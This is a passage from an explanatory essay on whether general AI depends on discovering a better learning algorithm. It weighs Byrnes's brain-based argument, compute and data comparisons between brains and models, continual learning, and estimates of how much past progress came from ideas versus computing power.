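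Cyc's failure doesn't prove that people can't write general intelligence by hand. Its budget was small compared with those of today's AI companies, and someone might find a better way to represent common sense. But Cyc went far beyond its original target without reaching the point where its progress was supposed to speed up. Hand-written programs have done best where people can state the whole task precisely. Deep Blue, the IBM system that beat the world chess champion in 1997, relied mostly on hand-written chess knowledge and very fast search, and it could not play draughts.

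A system can also learn without a neural network. In 2011 Joel Veness, Hutter, David Silver and two colleagues published a version of AIXI that an ordinary computer could run. They replaced the set of all programs with a much smaller set of rules that predict the next bit from the most recent bits. The system sampled possible futures at random because it could not examine all of them.

Without being told any rules, the same program learned noughts and crosses, a simplified poker game with three cards, and several small mazes. It played most of these games nearly as well as possible. It also improved at a version of Pac-Man in which it could see only part of the maze, but did not master the game.

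This is a success for the learning reading, because nobody wrote any strategy for these games into the program. AIXI can in principle discover any pattern that a program can describe, but reducing the computation it needs left a version that finds only patterns in the last few dozen bits or so. A photograph contains millions of bits, so this method could not have learned to recognise a cat in one.

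Veness and Silver later worked with the DeepMind team that trained a neural network to play Atari video games directly from the screen. In 2015 that team reported results on 49 games, using the same architecture and settings for each. The team kept AIXI's aim of a single learner for many tasks and used a neural network to make such a learner feasible to compute.

### Networks that write programs

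Minsky thought asking which approach is best was "simply a wrong question", and wanted systems that combined several. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, is a good modern example. It uses language models to write programs and ordinary software to test them.

A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes a test that scores any version. AlphaEvolve then repeatedly puts some of the best programs so far into a prompt, has a language model propose changes to the code, and runs and scores the new program. If the result is good, or usefully different from the others, AlphaEvolve adds the program to a database that it uses to build later prompts.

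One of AlphaEvolve's results concerns multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. The school method for two 4 × 4 matrices uses 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Treating a 4 × 4 matrix as a 2 × 2 matrix of smaller blocks and using his method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 and also works on blocks, so it can speed up larger multiplications in the same way.

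DeepMind also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known solutions to about 75% of them and found better ones for about 20%. A short program it wrote to assign jobs to machines in Google's data centres recovers on average 0.7% of the company's computing resources. These figures are DeepMind's own, but anyone can check the mathematical constructions it published.

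Levin search offers a simple way to understand AlphaEvolve's success. Suppose an improvement to a program takes 100 bits to write down. Blind search would need about 10³⁰ attempts to find it, while a system using a language model with a one-in-a-million chance of proposing it would need about a million. One in a million corresponds to about 20 bits, so the model's training has in effect supplied the other 80. Even if the network were only matching patterns, those patterns would reduce the number of attempts by a factor of about 10²⁴, and testing would filter out the bad guesses.

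AlphaEvolve produces ordinary code that an engineer can read, which avoids one of the disadvantages Karpathy described. The 2020 contest winner on the ARC puzzles also searched for programs, but a person supplied its library of useful operations. AlphaEvolve gets most of its ideas from a neural network. In DeepMind's experiments, it did worse with only a small language model or with the evolutionary loop switched off.

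AlphaEvolve still depends on people to choose the problem and write the test. DeepMind says the system's main limitation is that it needs an automatic test, the same condition Karpathy set for trained software. AlphaEvolve can improve a schedule because a computer can measure how much capacity the schedule wastes. It couldn't judge a new theory of dark matter unless someone first worked out how to score an explanation.

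Learning algorithms, on the other hand, can be measured, since a developer can train a network with each candidate and see how well it performs. AlphaEvolve has already cut the training time of Gemini, the family of models it runs on, by 1% by speeding up one of the basic calculations used in training. That change made the existing learning method run faster but didn't alter the method. Searching for a new learning algorithm would cost much more, because every attempt needs its own training run. Small runs would be cheaper, but an algorithm that does better in a small network may lose its advantage in a large one.

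## Whether the brain shows that a better learning method exists

Evolution has already found one learning algorithm that leads to general intelligence, and human brains run it. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, takes this as proof that a much better learning method than today's is waiting for someone to discover it. His argument in *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) runs roughly as follows:

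1. The cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, is more or less one learning algorithm. It consists of about 100 million similar units and starts with random connections.
2. The design of the whole brain has to fit in the genome, which is rather small.
3. That one design learned farming, science, computing and rocketry, although evolution had prepared it for none of them.
4. Nobody knows how it works. Dozens of theories of the cortex contradict one another, and their simulations are toys.
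5. So there is a very different learning algorithm that can reach general intelligence, and nobody has found it.

Byrnes also guesses that this algorithm would need only about one gaming graphics card, even for training from scratch. That guess could be wrong even if the five steps are right.

The second step is sound. The genome has about 3 billion letters, or 6 billion bits at two bits a letter, while the brain has roughly 150 trillion connections. That is about one bit for every 25,000 connections, so genes can specify a way of learning but not most of what a person ends up knowing. The first step is more controversial, but Byrnes does not need it, because the genome's size limits how much it can specify about the whole brain, not just the cortex.

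The weak point is the move from the fourth step to the fifth. If nobody understands the brain's learning method, nobody can be sure that it differs much from the methods we have. Researchers have invented a method before without knowing that the brain used it. According to Transformer, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto described temporal difference learning in the 1980s, years before anyone realised that the brain's dopamine system uses it. This method uses later estimates to correct earlier ones. To show that the brain has a better method, Byrnes needs evidence that it learns more from the same compute or data.

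### How much computing a brain does

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, compared four ways of estimating this. One of them counts signals. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ connections, each of which passes on between 0.1 and 1 signal per second, and imitating the effect of a signal might take between 1 and 100 FLOP:

low estimate = 10¹⁴ × 0.1 × 1 = 10¹³ FLOP per second

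high estimate = 10¹⁵ × 1 × 100 = 10¹⁷ FLOP per second

In his summary for Open Philanthropy, the foundation that published the report, Carlsmith calls it "more likely than not" that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is enough to match the brain's performance. This assumes the right software, which he says may be very hard to create.

This table multiplies each estimate by 10⁹ seconds, the age of a person who is almost 32. It compares the result with the compute used to train GPT-4, which was about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP according to the Epoch AI estimate that Byrnes uses. The last column assumes a gaming card that does 10¹⁴ FLOP per second.

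| Brain's FLOP per second | FLOP in 32 years | GPT-4's training used | Time on one gaming card |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10²² | 2,000 times as much | 3 years |
| 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | 20 times as much | 320 years |
| 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | A fifth as much | 32,000 years |

At the low estimate, the brain's method is far more efficient than GPT-4's, but at the high one the brain uses more compute than GPT-4 did, which alone might explain its better results. Byrnes expects training to take less than a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, or under about 2 × 10²² FLOP, which is near the bottom of the range. He bases this estimate on his views about which calculations the brain performs, but doesn't defend it in the essay.

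Memory is another problem for the single graphics card. A good card holds about 32 gigabytes, or one byte for every 4,700 connections in the brain. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026) reports Byrnes's answer that biology is full of detail that does no useful work. For example, an accurate physical model of a transistor has 22 parameters, but a computer only needs the transistor to be on or off. The paper also cites a finding on the other side, that an artificial network needed five to eight layers to imitate a single cortical neuron closely. Neither point settles the matter, because nobody knows how much of what the neuron does is useful for thinking.

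The know-how claim doesn't depend on the graphics card, however. It only requires existing computers to be big enough, and by Carlsmith's central estimate they have been since GPT-4. They can now meet even the high estimate, since Epoch AI puts the training of xAI's Grok 4 in 2025 at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. But Carlsmith leaves a chance of up to 10% that matching the brain takes more than 10²¹ FLOP per second. Thirty-two years at that rate would be 10³⁰ FLOP, or 2,000 times as much as Grok 4's training used.

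A critic replying to Byrnes's essay makes a more practical objection. The first working version of a new method will probably be wasteful, and might need 1,000 times as much compute as a human lifetime. By the central estimate, that is 10²⁷ FLOP, twice the figure for Grok 4. Someone with the right idea could therefore still need one of the world's largest data centres to confirm it.

### A child's words and a model's tokens

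The gap in data is much larger than the gap in compute. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* estimates that a 12-year-old has heard about 100 million words. Developers train leading models on up to 40 trillion tokens. At three words to four tokens, that is up to 30 trillion words, or 300,000 times as many as the child has heard.

The BabyLM contests, held every year since 2023, test how much a network can learn from roughly the amount of language a child encounters. Entrants may train on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller category. In the first contest, the best entries outscored models trained on trillions of words. The tests were the contest's own and mostly covered grammar and short comprehension tasks. Many teams tried training their networks on easy text before hard text, but this helped little.

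So a network can learn a lot of grammar from the number of words a child hears. But the winners did this by going over the same text hundreds of times, and the organisers of the second contest found that scores rose with the compute an entrant used. The tests also don't show that any of these networks could talk like a twelve-year-old. The contests are evidence that the usual way of training wastes data, which isn't surprising, since text is cheap and most developers have had little reason to use less of it.

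One explanation for the rest of the gap is that children don't learn from words alone. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* estimates what a child's eyes send to the brain by the age of 12 and compares it with the information in the largest public training collections:

child: 12 million bits per second × 200 million waking seconds = 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits

model: 40 trillion tokens × 4 bits = 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits

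By this count, the child receives 15 times as much as the model. But Patel (2026), in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, and Byrnes both point out that people born blind are just as intelligent as everyone else. Patel adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading are also fully intelligent, though they take in far less language than hearing people. This is strong evidence that sheer volume of sensation does not explain human learning. Touch, movement and other people's reactions could still matter a lot, since they let a child act and see what happens.

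Size is another possible explanation, because larger networks need less data to do equally well. The brain has perhaps 15 times as many connections as the largest language models have weights, if rumours about the size of those models are right. A formula that researchers at DeepMind published in 2022 predicts a language model's error from its number of weights *N* and its number of training tokens *D*:

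error = *E* + *A* ÷ *N*^0.34 + *B* ÷ *D*^0.28

*E* is the error that no amount of training removes, and *A* and *B* are constants. When a developer divides a compute budget optimally between weights and data, the error due to limited size is 0.82 times the error due to limited data. An infinitely large network would have no error from limited size, so it could have 1.82 times as much error from limited data and still perform equally well. Because the error from limited data shrinks so slowly as data increase, the network would need about 8.5 times less data.

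Patel's own figure is about ten, and he concludes that humans must be "on a different scaling curve altogether". The saving is larger for a small model trained on far more text than is ideal for its size. For 8 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens, the same formula gives a factor of about 55, which is still far below 300,000. The formula describes transformers that learn from text in the usual way, so it doesn't rule out that another kind of network would gain more from size. But it does mean that scaling up today's models would not make them learn from as little as a child does.

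### What the learner already knows

Comparisons between people and machines can also be unfair because people rarely start without relevant knowledge. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* describes a 2018 experiment in which Rachit Dubey and colleagues replaced the ladders, keys and monsters in a simple video game with plain blocks and disguised which surfaces a player could stand on. People finished the original game in under two minutes, while those who played the altered version took more than 20. Most of the changes hardly affected a learning program that the team tested on a smaller game, because it had no prior knowledge of what such objects do. Much of the players' apparent speed at learning the original game therefore came from knowledge they already had.

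In reply to the essay, Byrnes accepted that a teenager also brings years of experience to driving lessons. He said his argument still holds because nobody can take a general learning algorithm, give it the equivalent of 18 years of varied experience in videos, books and virtual worlds, and then teach it to drive in 30 hours. If such an algorithm existed, he said, robotaxi companies would have used it because it would have been much easier than what they did. The essay's author thinks a greatly enlarged version of an existing method would have about a 60% chance of learning, from two years of real driving, to drive as well as a person. The resulting model would be too big for a car's computer, which in a Tesla has 16 gigabytes of memory.

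That method is EfficientZero V2, which learns a model of how a game works and then practises inside it. After two hours of play on each of 26 Atari games, it beat the human score on 15 of them. It did very badly on games with rare rewards, scoring 100 on Private Eye against about 70,000 for a person. So networks can already learn very fast from real experience when rewards are frequent.

Byrnes thinks imagined practice should count as much as real practice. The chess program AlphaZero trained on 40 million games against itself, and he would find that number just as important if all but a hundred of them had taken place "in its head". His view is reasonable when the question is how the brain works, because a person replaying a memory isn't taking in much new information. But for an engineer who has plenty of compute and little real data, imagined practice is a good solution.

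Evolution is the most common explanation for what people know at birth. The genome is too small to store anything like a trained network's weights, but a few well-chosen bits can save a great deal of learning. Transformer mentions that babies only minutes old prefer blobs arranged like a smiling face to other patterns, which directs their attention to the people they will learn from. Hunger, pain and curiosity guide learning in a similar way. Curiosity is fairly easy to copy. Programs that earn extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations have learned Atari games that earlier programs had failed to learn.

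This objection doesn't refute Byrnes's conclusion, but it makes it less useful. Even if the finished design is short, evolution took hundreds of millions of years to find it, and some of the drives that make it work may be hard to rediscover. Patel also points out that the head start doesn't explain why models still need so much training to learn later skills. An educated person can learn a new programming language without a hundred professors. A language model has already read more than any person, yet developers still pay hundreds of experts to write examples for each new skill and have the model attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times.

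However, a trained model can often use an unfamiliar notation after one example. Models therefore learn quickly when a new task is close enough to what they have already learned, but slowly when their weights have to change.

The two sides agree on more than their conclusions suggest. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* grants that today's language models lack a good way to practise inside a model of the world and to go on learning after release. It disagrees with Byrnes about whether the remedy will be something new and how much compute it will need. Most known ways to learn from less data use more compute, whereas Byrnes expects the remedy to use less.

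### Learning that lasts

People also keep what they learn. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025) quotes Byrnes's example of skilled immigrants, who fit into a new economy straight away because they learn whatever the job requires. Language models can't do this in the same way. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) notes that, with their weights frozen, they "learn nothing from their conversations with users".

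*You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (Byrnes, 2026) argues that training a model to imitate people will not fix this. Byrnes imagines a network that starts with random weights and learns the Atari game Breakout by trial and error, improving over a million rounds. A transformer is trained on the whole process to predict the network's moves. Then its weights are frozen, and it plays another 10 million moves. The original network would have kept improving over those moves, perhaps with tactics it had never used before. Byrnes predicts that the transformer would not, because it would have to reproduce the effect of millions of changes to the network's weights without changing its own.

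In his other thought experiment, developers train a language model on text that contains no trace of linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices, and then put several textbooks on the subject into its context. Byrnes is confident that the model could not solve hard problems that go beyond the books. A chapter on eigenvectors makes no sense to a reader who doesn't understand matrix multiplication, and the model has only a fixed number of layers in which to work up from multiplication to eigenvectors. A student would study for weeks, and her brain would change as she learned, gradually making the later chapters understandable.

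The main reply in the comments is that a model doesn't have to do all this in one pass. It can write down an explanation of matrices in terms that suit it, then read that back and use it to work out the next idea. Training on long tasks could reward the model for writing notes that turn out to help. The theorems on chain of thought support this in principle, since a transformer that writes out its steps can run any program, including one that learns.

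Byrnes accepts the theorem but not the conclusion. He says that following a program step by step is different from understanding what it is about. He regards the model's notes as more textbook material, which it has to make sense of from the beginning each time it produces a token. If someone sent the student's notes back to her earlier self, she would still need weeks to learn from them.

Nobody has run the linear algebra experiment, so both sides are guessing about how much a model can learn from notes. The ARC-AGI-3 results, which came after most of this exchange, partly support the reply. GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar games with its weights frozen, and did much better when it could keep its earlier reasoning. But a person can learn one of those games in a single sitting. Byrnes already allows that learning in context might match what people learn in a minute or so, but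 his claim is about what they learn over months or years.

His title also claims more than his argument proves. Some commenters pointed out that the obstacle he describes is the transformer's fixed depth, which would limit the model however it was trained. Others noted that developers now train language models by reward as well as by imitation. Byrnes admitted that he had conflated several claims.

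A third possibility is to let the weights change. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) uses one model as both teacher and student. The teacher is given a task together with an expert's demonstration, while the student is given only the task and makes its own attempt. Training then moves the student's predictions towards the teacher's, so the model learns to do without the demonstration what it could previously do only with it. This works only if the teacher understands the demonstration, and Byrnes doubts that it would when the ideas are as new to it as linear algebra would be to a model never trained on it.

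Byrnes says that if a method of this type succeeded, the learning would come from the code that gathers data and runs gradient descent, not from imitation. That would be a new learning algorithm wrapped around a neural network. Its success would support the know-how claim and count against the classifier argument.

People at AI companies have been more optimistic. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* quotes Dario Amodei, who said in August 2025 that continual learning was probably "not as difficult as it seems". His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington, Saxena and colleagues, July 2026) still called it the next question for the field, and observed that most researchers treat it as a problem of managing what is in the model's context.

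### Networks that learn differently

Sutton, Ilya Sutskever and Yann LeCun all think current language models learn in the wrong way, and each has a different idea of how to fix this.

Sutton told Patel in September 2025 that language models learn what a person would say, not what will happen in the world. He argued that they have no goal whose success or failure can be checked against what happens in the world. A squirrel learns without lessons, by acting and noticing the results. Sutton thinks that anyone who understood a squirrel's mind would be most of the way to understanding a human one, and that language is a thin layer on top.

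Sutton doesn't think ordinary gradient descent is good enough for a lifetime of learning. In a 2024 paper in Nature, Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained a network on a long series of small tasks, each to tell two kinds of photograph apart. With a typical setting, it got 89% right on an early task but only 77% on the 2,000th, about as well as a network with no hidden layers. It had gradually become worse at learning. The researchers solved the problem by repeatedly resetting a small number of little-used units to random weights during training. This small change to the learning algorithm worked where more compute had not, and the network was still trained by gradient descent.

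Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in November 2025 that models generalise dramatically worse than people. He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes brilliant at it, while another practises for 100 hours, does well, and has the better career. Like Byrnes, he sees human learning as proof that something better is possible, but he said neurons may do more computing than people think, which would make human learning harder to copy. The field is "back to the age of research again, just with big computers", Transformer quotes him as saying. He says he has ideas about the missing principle but can't discuss them, so nobody outside his company can judge them. He presents the principle as one of machine learning, and nothing he has said suggests that he wants to give up networks.

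LeCun has published far more detail. His design is called JEPA, for Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, and its training on video works like this:

1. Hide part of a video.
2. Have one network, the encoder, turn the visible part into a representation, and a second encoder do the same for the hidden part.
3. Have a third network predict the hidden part's representation from the visible part's.
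4. Use gradient descent to bring the prediction closer to the real representation.

A system that predicts every pixel must predict how each leaf on a tree will move in the wind. JEPA can omit the leaves' motion from its representation and keep the car driving past. But it could also omit everything, with both encoders producing the same numbers for every video, which would make the predictions perfectly accurate but useless. LeCun's team prevents this by making the second encoder a slowly updated copy of the first, rather than adjusting it directly by gradient descent.

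Meta trained V-JEPA 2, the June 2025 version, on more than a million hours of video. It then trained the network on 62 hours of robot arm recordings to predict how an arm's movements would change the scene. To have a robot move a cup, an operator gives it a picture of the desired result. The system turns this picture into a representation, predicts the outcomes of many possible sequences of movements, and makes the first movement of the sequence that ends closest to the goal. Then it looks again and repeats the process. Robots using this method moved objects they had never seen before.

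Sixty-two hours is impressively little, but a million hours is 114 years of continuous video, so JEPA's total is still far more than a child needs. The robot result also came from Meta, not AMI Labs, the company LeCun started after leaving Meta. AMI Labs wants systems that can predict the effects of actions in general, including abstract ones such as entering a new market. Transformer describes this as an aim, and says that planning with such models has so far worked only for fairly short and specific tasks.

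Even proposals that start from the brain often involve neural networks. Gwern Branwen's *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* suggests that brains differ from language models because brains are vastly oversized networks that learn in very large steps from a small and varied set of examples. If so, developers could try this approach with existing tools. Byrnes himself expects the missing algorithm to be ordinary machine-learning code, perhaps including gradient descent or temporal difference learning.

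### Why nobody has found it yet

If a much better method exists and is simple, it is odd that an industry spending hundreds of billions of dollars hasn't found it. Byrnes concedes that very profitable breakthroughs rarely go undiscovered for years. He offers a few exceptions, including wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin, but hardly anyone was looking for those. His comparison with the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics, is better. People have tried hard to prove it for more than 160 years, with a million-dollar prize on offer since 2000, and the proof might still be elegant.

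Levin search shows why a short program can be hard to find, since every extra bit doubles the number of candidates. Overmann (2026), in *Creating Intelligence*, proposes an algorithm for the cortex that has no graded weights and learns by switching connections on. It fits into 50 lines of code, and Overmann says that this brevity "strongly indicates biological plausibility". But far more programs of that length are useless than useful, so brevity is no sign that the algorithm is right. The work includes a test on handwritten digits, which many other methods also handle well, and leaves even basic language for the future.

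The code for a transformer is short too. The critic who commented on Byrnes's essay says that a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, but that turning that core into today's systems still took many years of work. The genome argument therefore doesn't distinguish the brain from the networks we have, since in both a short procedure builds a very large learned system from experience. Byrnes expects the brain's procedure to need only zero to 30 person-years of further work once it does anything impressive. That would be very different from the history of language models, and his main reason for expecting it is that the core is simple.

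Backpropagation needs error signals to travel backwards through the network in a coordinated way that seems impossible for neurons, so neuroscientists have invented several learning rules that avoid it. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* reports that none of them has so far matched backpropagation on large networks. Neurons are slow and noisy and can signal only to their neighbours, and a learning rule that evolved to suit those limits may have no advantage on a chip. The brain's advantage could instead lie in how it chooses what to attend to, what it counts as a reward, or how it combines new memories with old ones. Engineers have tested far fewer alternatives in these areas than replacements for gradient descent.

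## How much past progress came from ideas and how much from computing power

If AGI depends on finding a better algorithm, we would expect better algorithms to account for a good part of the progress so far. "The Bitter Lesson", the essay people quote most on this question, makes a narrower argument than its reputation suggests, although it seems to credit computing power.

### What "The Bitter Lesson" claims

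*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argues that as the cost of computation falls and computers get faster, programs that rely on learning or search overtake those built on human knowledge. Researchers usually work as if their computing power will stay fixed, in which case the main way to improve a program is to build in what people know about the problem. This helps at first, but Sutton describes learning or search winning out later in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He credits Deep Blue's 1997 victory to massive search, although its designers had also given it a lot of chess knowledge.

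His second point is that the contents of minds are too complicated for anyone to write down, so developers should build in "only the meta-methods that can find and capture this arbitrary complexity". He names two such methods, search and learning.

Sutton therefore ranks ideas by whether they can use more compute, rather than ranking compute above ideas. People still had to invent backpropagation and the transformer, and extra compute doesn't help a method that can't use it. For example, the network that could only multiply its input by a weight would not have learned to square numbers, however fast the computer.

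"The Bitter Lesson" gives examples but no measurements, and it can be hard to apply to a particular system. For example, Sutton told Patel in 2025 that language models use massive computation, as the essay recommends, but are also a way of putting in a lot of human knowledge.

### What a doubling of compute buys

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a network's error from the resources used to train it. In terms of compute, it usually looks like this:

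error = *E* + *k* ÷ *C*^*a*

*C* is the compute, *k* is a constant, and the exponent *a* sets how fast the error falls. As in the DeepMind formula for weights and tokens, *E* is the error that no amount of training removes.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, put *E* at 1.9 and *a* at 0.093 for the small transformers they trained. Suppose a network of this kind has an error of 2.9, of which 1.0 is avoidable. If its developers double the compute:

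avoidable error = 1.0 ÷ 2^0.093 ≈ 0.94

total error = 1.9 + 0.94 = 2.84

The doubling removes about 6% of the avoidable error, which raises the probability the model typically assigns to the correct next token from 5.5% to a little under 6%. The next doubling removes about 6% of what is left. Halving the avoidable error takes almost 11 doublings, or about 1,700 times the compute. These figures depend heavily on the exponent. DeepMind's researchers, using different text and a different way of splitting it into tokens, got an exponent of 0.154. At that rate, a doubling removes 10% of the avoidable error, and halving it takes 90 times the compute.

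Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI made scaling laws for language models famous in 2020. They advised developers with ten times the compute to make the network 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 networks and concluded that network size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion. Their model Chinchilla beat DeepMind's earlier Gopher with roughly the same training compute. Chinchilla had 70 billion weights and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of text, while Gopher had 280 billion weights and was trained on only 300 billion tokens.

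Later researchers traced Kaplan's mistake to the small size of his test networks and to details of how his group counted weights and set up training. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at 2023 levels of compute, the correction was worth a 3.7-fold increase in compute. It needed no new architecture or faster chips, but Hoffmann's team had to train hundreds of networks to find it.

### How fast methods have improved

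Researchers measure algorithmic progress by the drop in compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) applied this measure to image recognition. By 2019, developers could match AlexNet, the network that started the deep learning boom in 2012, with 44 times less compute. Over the same period, the usual improvement in chips would have cut the cost by a factor of 11.

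For language models, the estimates are much further apart. Anson Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance fell by a factor of about 3 each year between 2012 and 2023. Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated a factor of 6 in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the AI safety institute MIRI, gives a factor of 16 or 60, depending on the averaging method.

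The 2025 paper by Ho and colleagues shows where much of the uncertainty comes from. A single test soon becomes too easy for new models, so it can't be used to compare models over many years. The researchers therefore put 179 models and 38 tests on one scale, where a model whose ability equals a test's difficulty should score 50% on it. GPT-4's ability is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65.

Next, they had to separate the effect of compute from the effect of better methods. They used Meta's Llama models, which come in families that share a training recipe but differ in size. Within a family, any gain in ability should come from compute alone, and on average the gain was 0.168 points for each 2.7-fold increase in compute. Across leading models from all companies, ability at a given level of compute rose by 0.297 points a year. The yearly saving is therefore:

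*e*^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

But the estimate of progress from better methods depends on which model family is used to measure the effect of compute. The first Llama models give a factor of 5, the second generation gives 4, and Llama 3.1 gives 20. When compute appears to have little effect within a family, the calculation attributes the rest of the improvement to better methods. With statistical error included, the estimates range from 1, meaning no progress, to 50.

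The same paper allows a direct estimate of the split. Leading models gained about 0.55 points of ability a year, and would have gained about 0.3 points from better methods if compute had been held constant. That is slightly more than half the total gain, but the plausible range is 0.1 to 0.5 points, or about a fifth to nine tenths of it.

MIRI used a different method and a later period, 2023 to 2025. For each level of ability, its researcher found the models that had reached that level with the least compute so far and drew a line through them to estimate how fast the required compute was falling. The median estimate is a factor of 16 a year, and a mean with subjective weights is a factor of 60.

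This measures how little compute developers need to repeat an earlier result. One way to reduce it is distillation, which means training a small network on a larger one's output. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of an earlier model, BERT, and took only 3% of the compute to train. DistilBERT could not have existed without BERT, so such reductions don't show that anyone could have built the best model of the day with less compute.

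There are also very few models from which to estimate a trend. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. Taken at face value, that is a fivefold improvement in a month, or a factor of 5¹² (244 million) per year. Epoch AI's article estimates a factor of 10 per year, with a range from 2 to 50, but describes this as a guess that could easily change.

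### Gains that appear only at large scale

A factor of 10 a year is hard to reconcile with the changes in network design. Epoch AI points out that this rate would imply a million-fold improvement over the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, yet the two designs are not very different.

Ho's 2024 study implied that methods had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues looked for the inventions responsible by taking a small modern transformer, replacing its improvements with older versions, and measuring how much extra compute it then needed. Most of the improvements cut the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. All of them together, including the switch to transformers from LSTMs, the networks that had dominated language processing until then, cut it by a factor of 7.9. Adding published estimates for things they hadn't tested, such as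 better data, raised the total only to a factor of 76.

The researchers found most of the missing factor by comparing networks of different sizes. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. When the researchers extended the curves to the compute of a typical 2023 model, they estimated that the switch to early transformers alone reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352.

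An old invention can save more compute as the amount of compute grows. Suppose an old method's error falls as 1 ÷ *C*^0.05 and a new method's as 1 ÷ *C*^0.1, where *C* is compute. With 100 units, the old method matches the new one running on 10, so the new method saves a factor of 10. With a million units, the old method matches the new one running on 1,000, so the new method saves a factor of 1,000. Someone who measured progress as compute grew from 100 units to a million would see methods becoming a hundred times better, even if nobody had invented anything new in that time.

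By this reconstruction, methods improved by a factor of 3,360 in total. Ho's 2024 study puts the growth in raw compute over about the same period at seven factors of ten. Together, the two give this rough breakdown:

| Source of the gain | Factor | Share, counted in factors of ten |
|---|---|---|
| More compute | 10 million | 66% |
| Ideas whose value grew with compute | 1,300 | 30% |
| Ideas that help equally at any size | 2.6 | 4% |

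The progress in the middle row depended on both ideas and compute. Ideas produced a third of all the progress if that row is credited to them, and almost none if it is credited to compute. A 2023 developer without the transformer would have needed hundreds of times as much compute, but the transformer would have been a modest improvement without the extra compute. Gundlach and colleagues think that, at the smallest scales, better methods may have contributed less than better chips.

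The measured speed of progress even depends on which older model is used as the baseline. Successive large transformers of a recent type become 63% more efficient every year relative to LSTMs, because they keep growing. The same models are always twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so they show no yearly progress against that baseline.

These figures assume that the curves hold up to about 100,000 times more compute than the experiments used, where the largest transformer had 29 million weights. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale transformers and much less time on LSTMs, so better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap. The reconstruction is still below Ho's estimate by a factor of 6.5.

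### Better text and longer thought

Some of the remaining progress came from better training data. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published in September 2026, describes an experiment that combined training recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. The experimenters trained a small network on each combination they tried and tested it on ten fairly easy sets of questions.

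The 2019 collection contained about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 collection came from a scrape of the whole web, filtered by a classifier trained to pick the pages most likely to improve a model. Better text cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. If these gains were independent, using both would cut compute by a factor of 44 (12.0 × 3.7). The actual factor was only about 15, so the gains partly overlap.

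Choosing better text takes know-how, but it isn't the kind of learning algorithm the know-how claim is about. If most of the savings came from text, history gives less support to the view that everything depends on finding the right algorithm. However, the experiment used at most 10¹⁹ FLOP per network, a tiny amount by today's standards, so it can't measure the role of better recipes in making very large training runs possible. Dwarkesh Podcast argues that this was their main value, since many things break as networks grow.

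The strongest recent case for ideas is the training method behind reasoning models. Ho and colleagues tested for changes in the rate of progress and detected a speed-up in April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 points of ability a year. Every model that set a new high after October 2024 was a reasoning model. Their test is unreliable, since it also detected a speed-up in 38% of simulated histories that had none, but a separate analysis of the length of tasks AI systems can complete found a similar speed-up.

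Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the first reasoning models achieved a gain equivalent to using about ten times the training compute, though they needed more compute for every answer. That gain may also have depended on model size. Epoch AI thinks this kind of training would probably have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2.

### New methods on old problems

We can also measure the effect of one factor while holding the other fixed. Andrej Karpathy did this in 2022 with one of the first practical neural networks, which Yann LeCun and colleagues had trained in 1989 to read handwritten digits from the mail. It had about 9,760 weights and learned from 7,291 small images. Training took three days on a workstation of the time and 90 seconds on Karpathy's laptop, about 3,000 times faster.

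The original network misread 5.0% of new digits. Karpathy's copy, trained on a close substitute for the lost original images, misread 4.1%, or 82 out of 2,007. He then brought in methods from the intervening 33 years, one after another:

| Change | New digits misread |
|---|---|
| Copy of the 1989 network | 4.1% |
| Modern error measure and a better version of gradient descent | 3.6% |
| Training images shifted slightly at random | 2.2% |
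| Random switching-off of units (dropout), with ReLU units | 1.6% |
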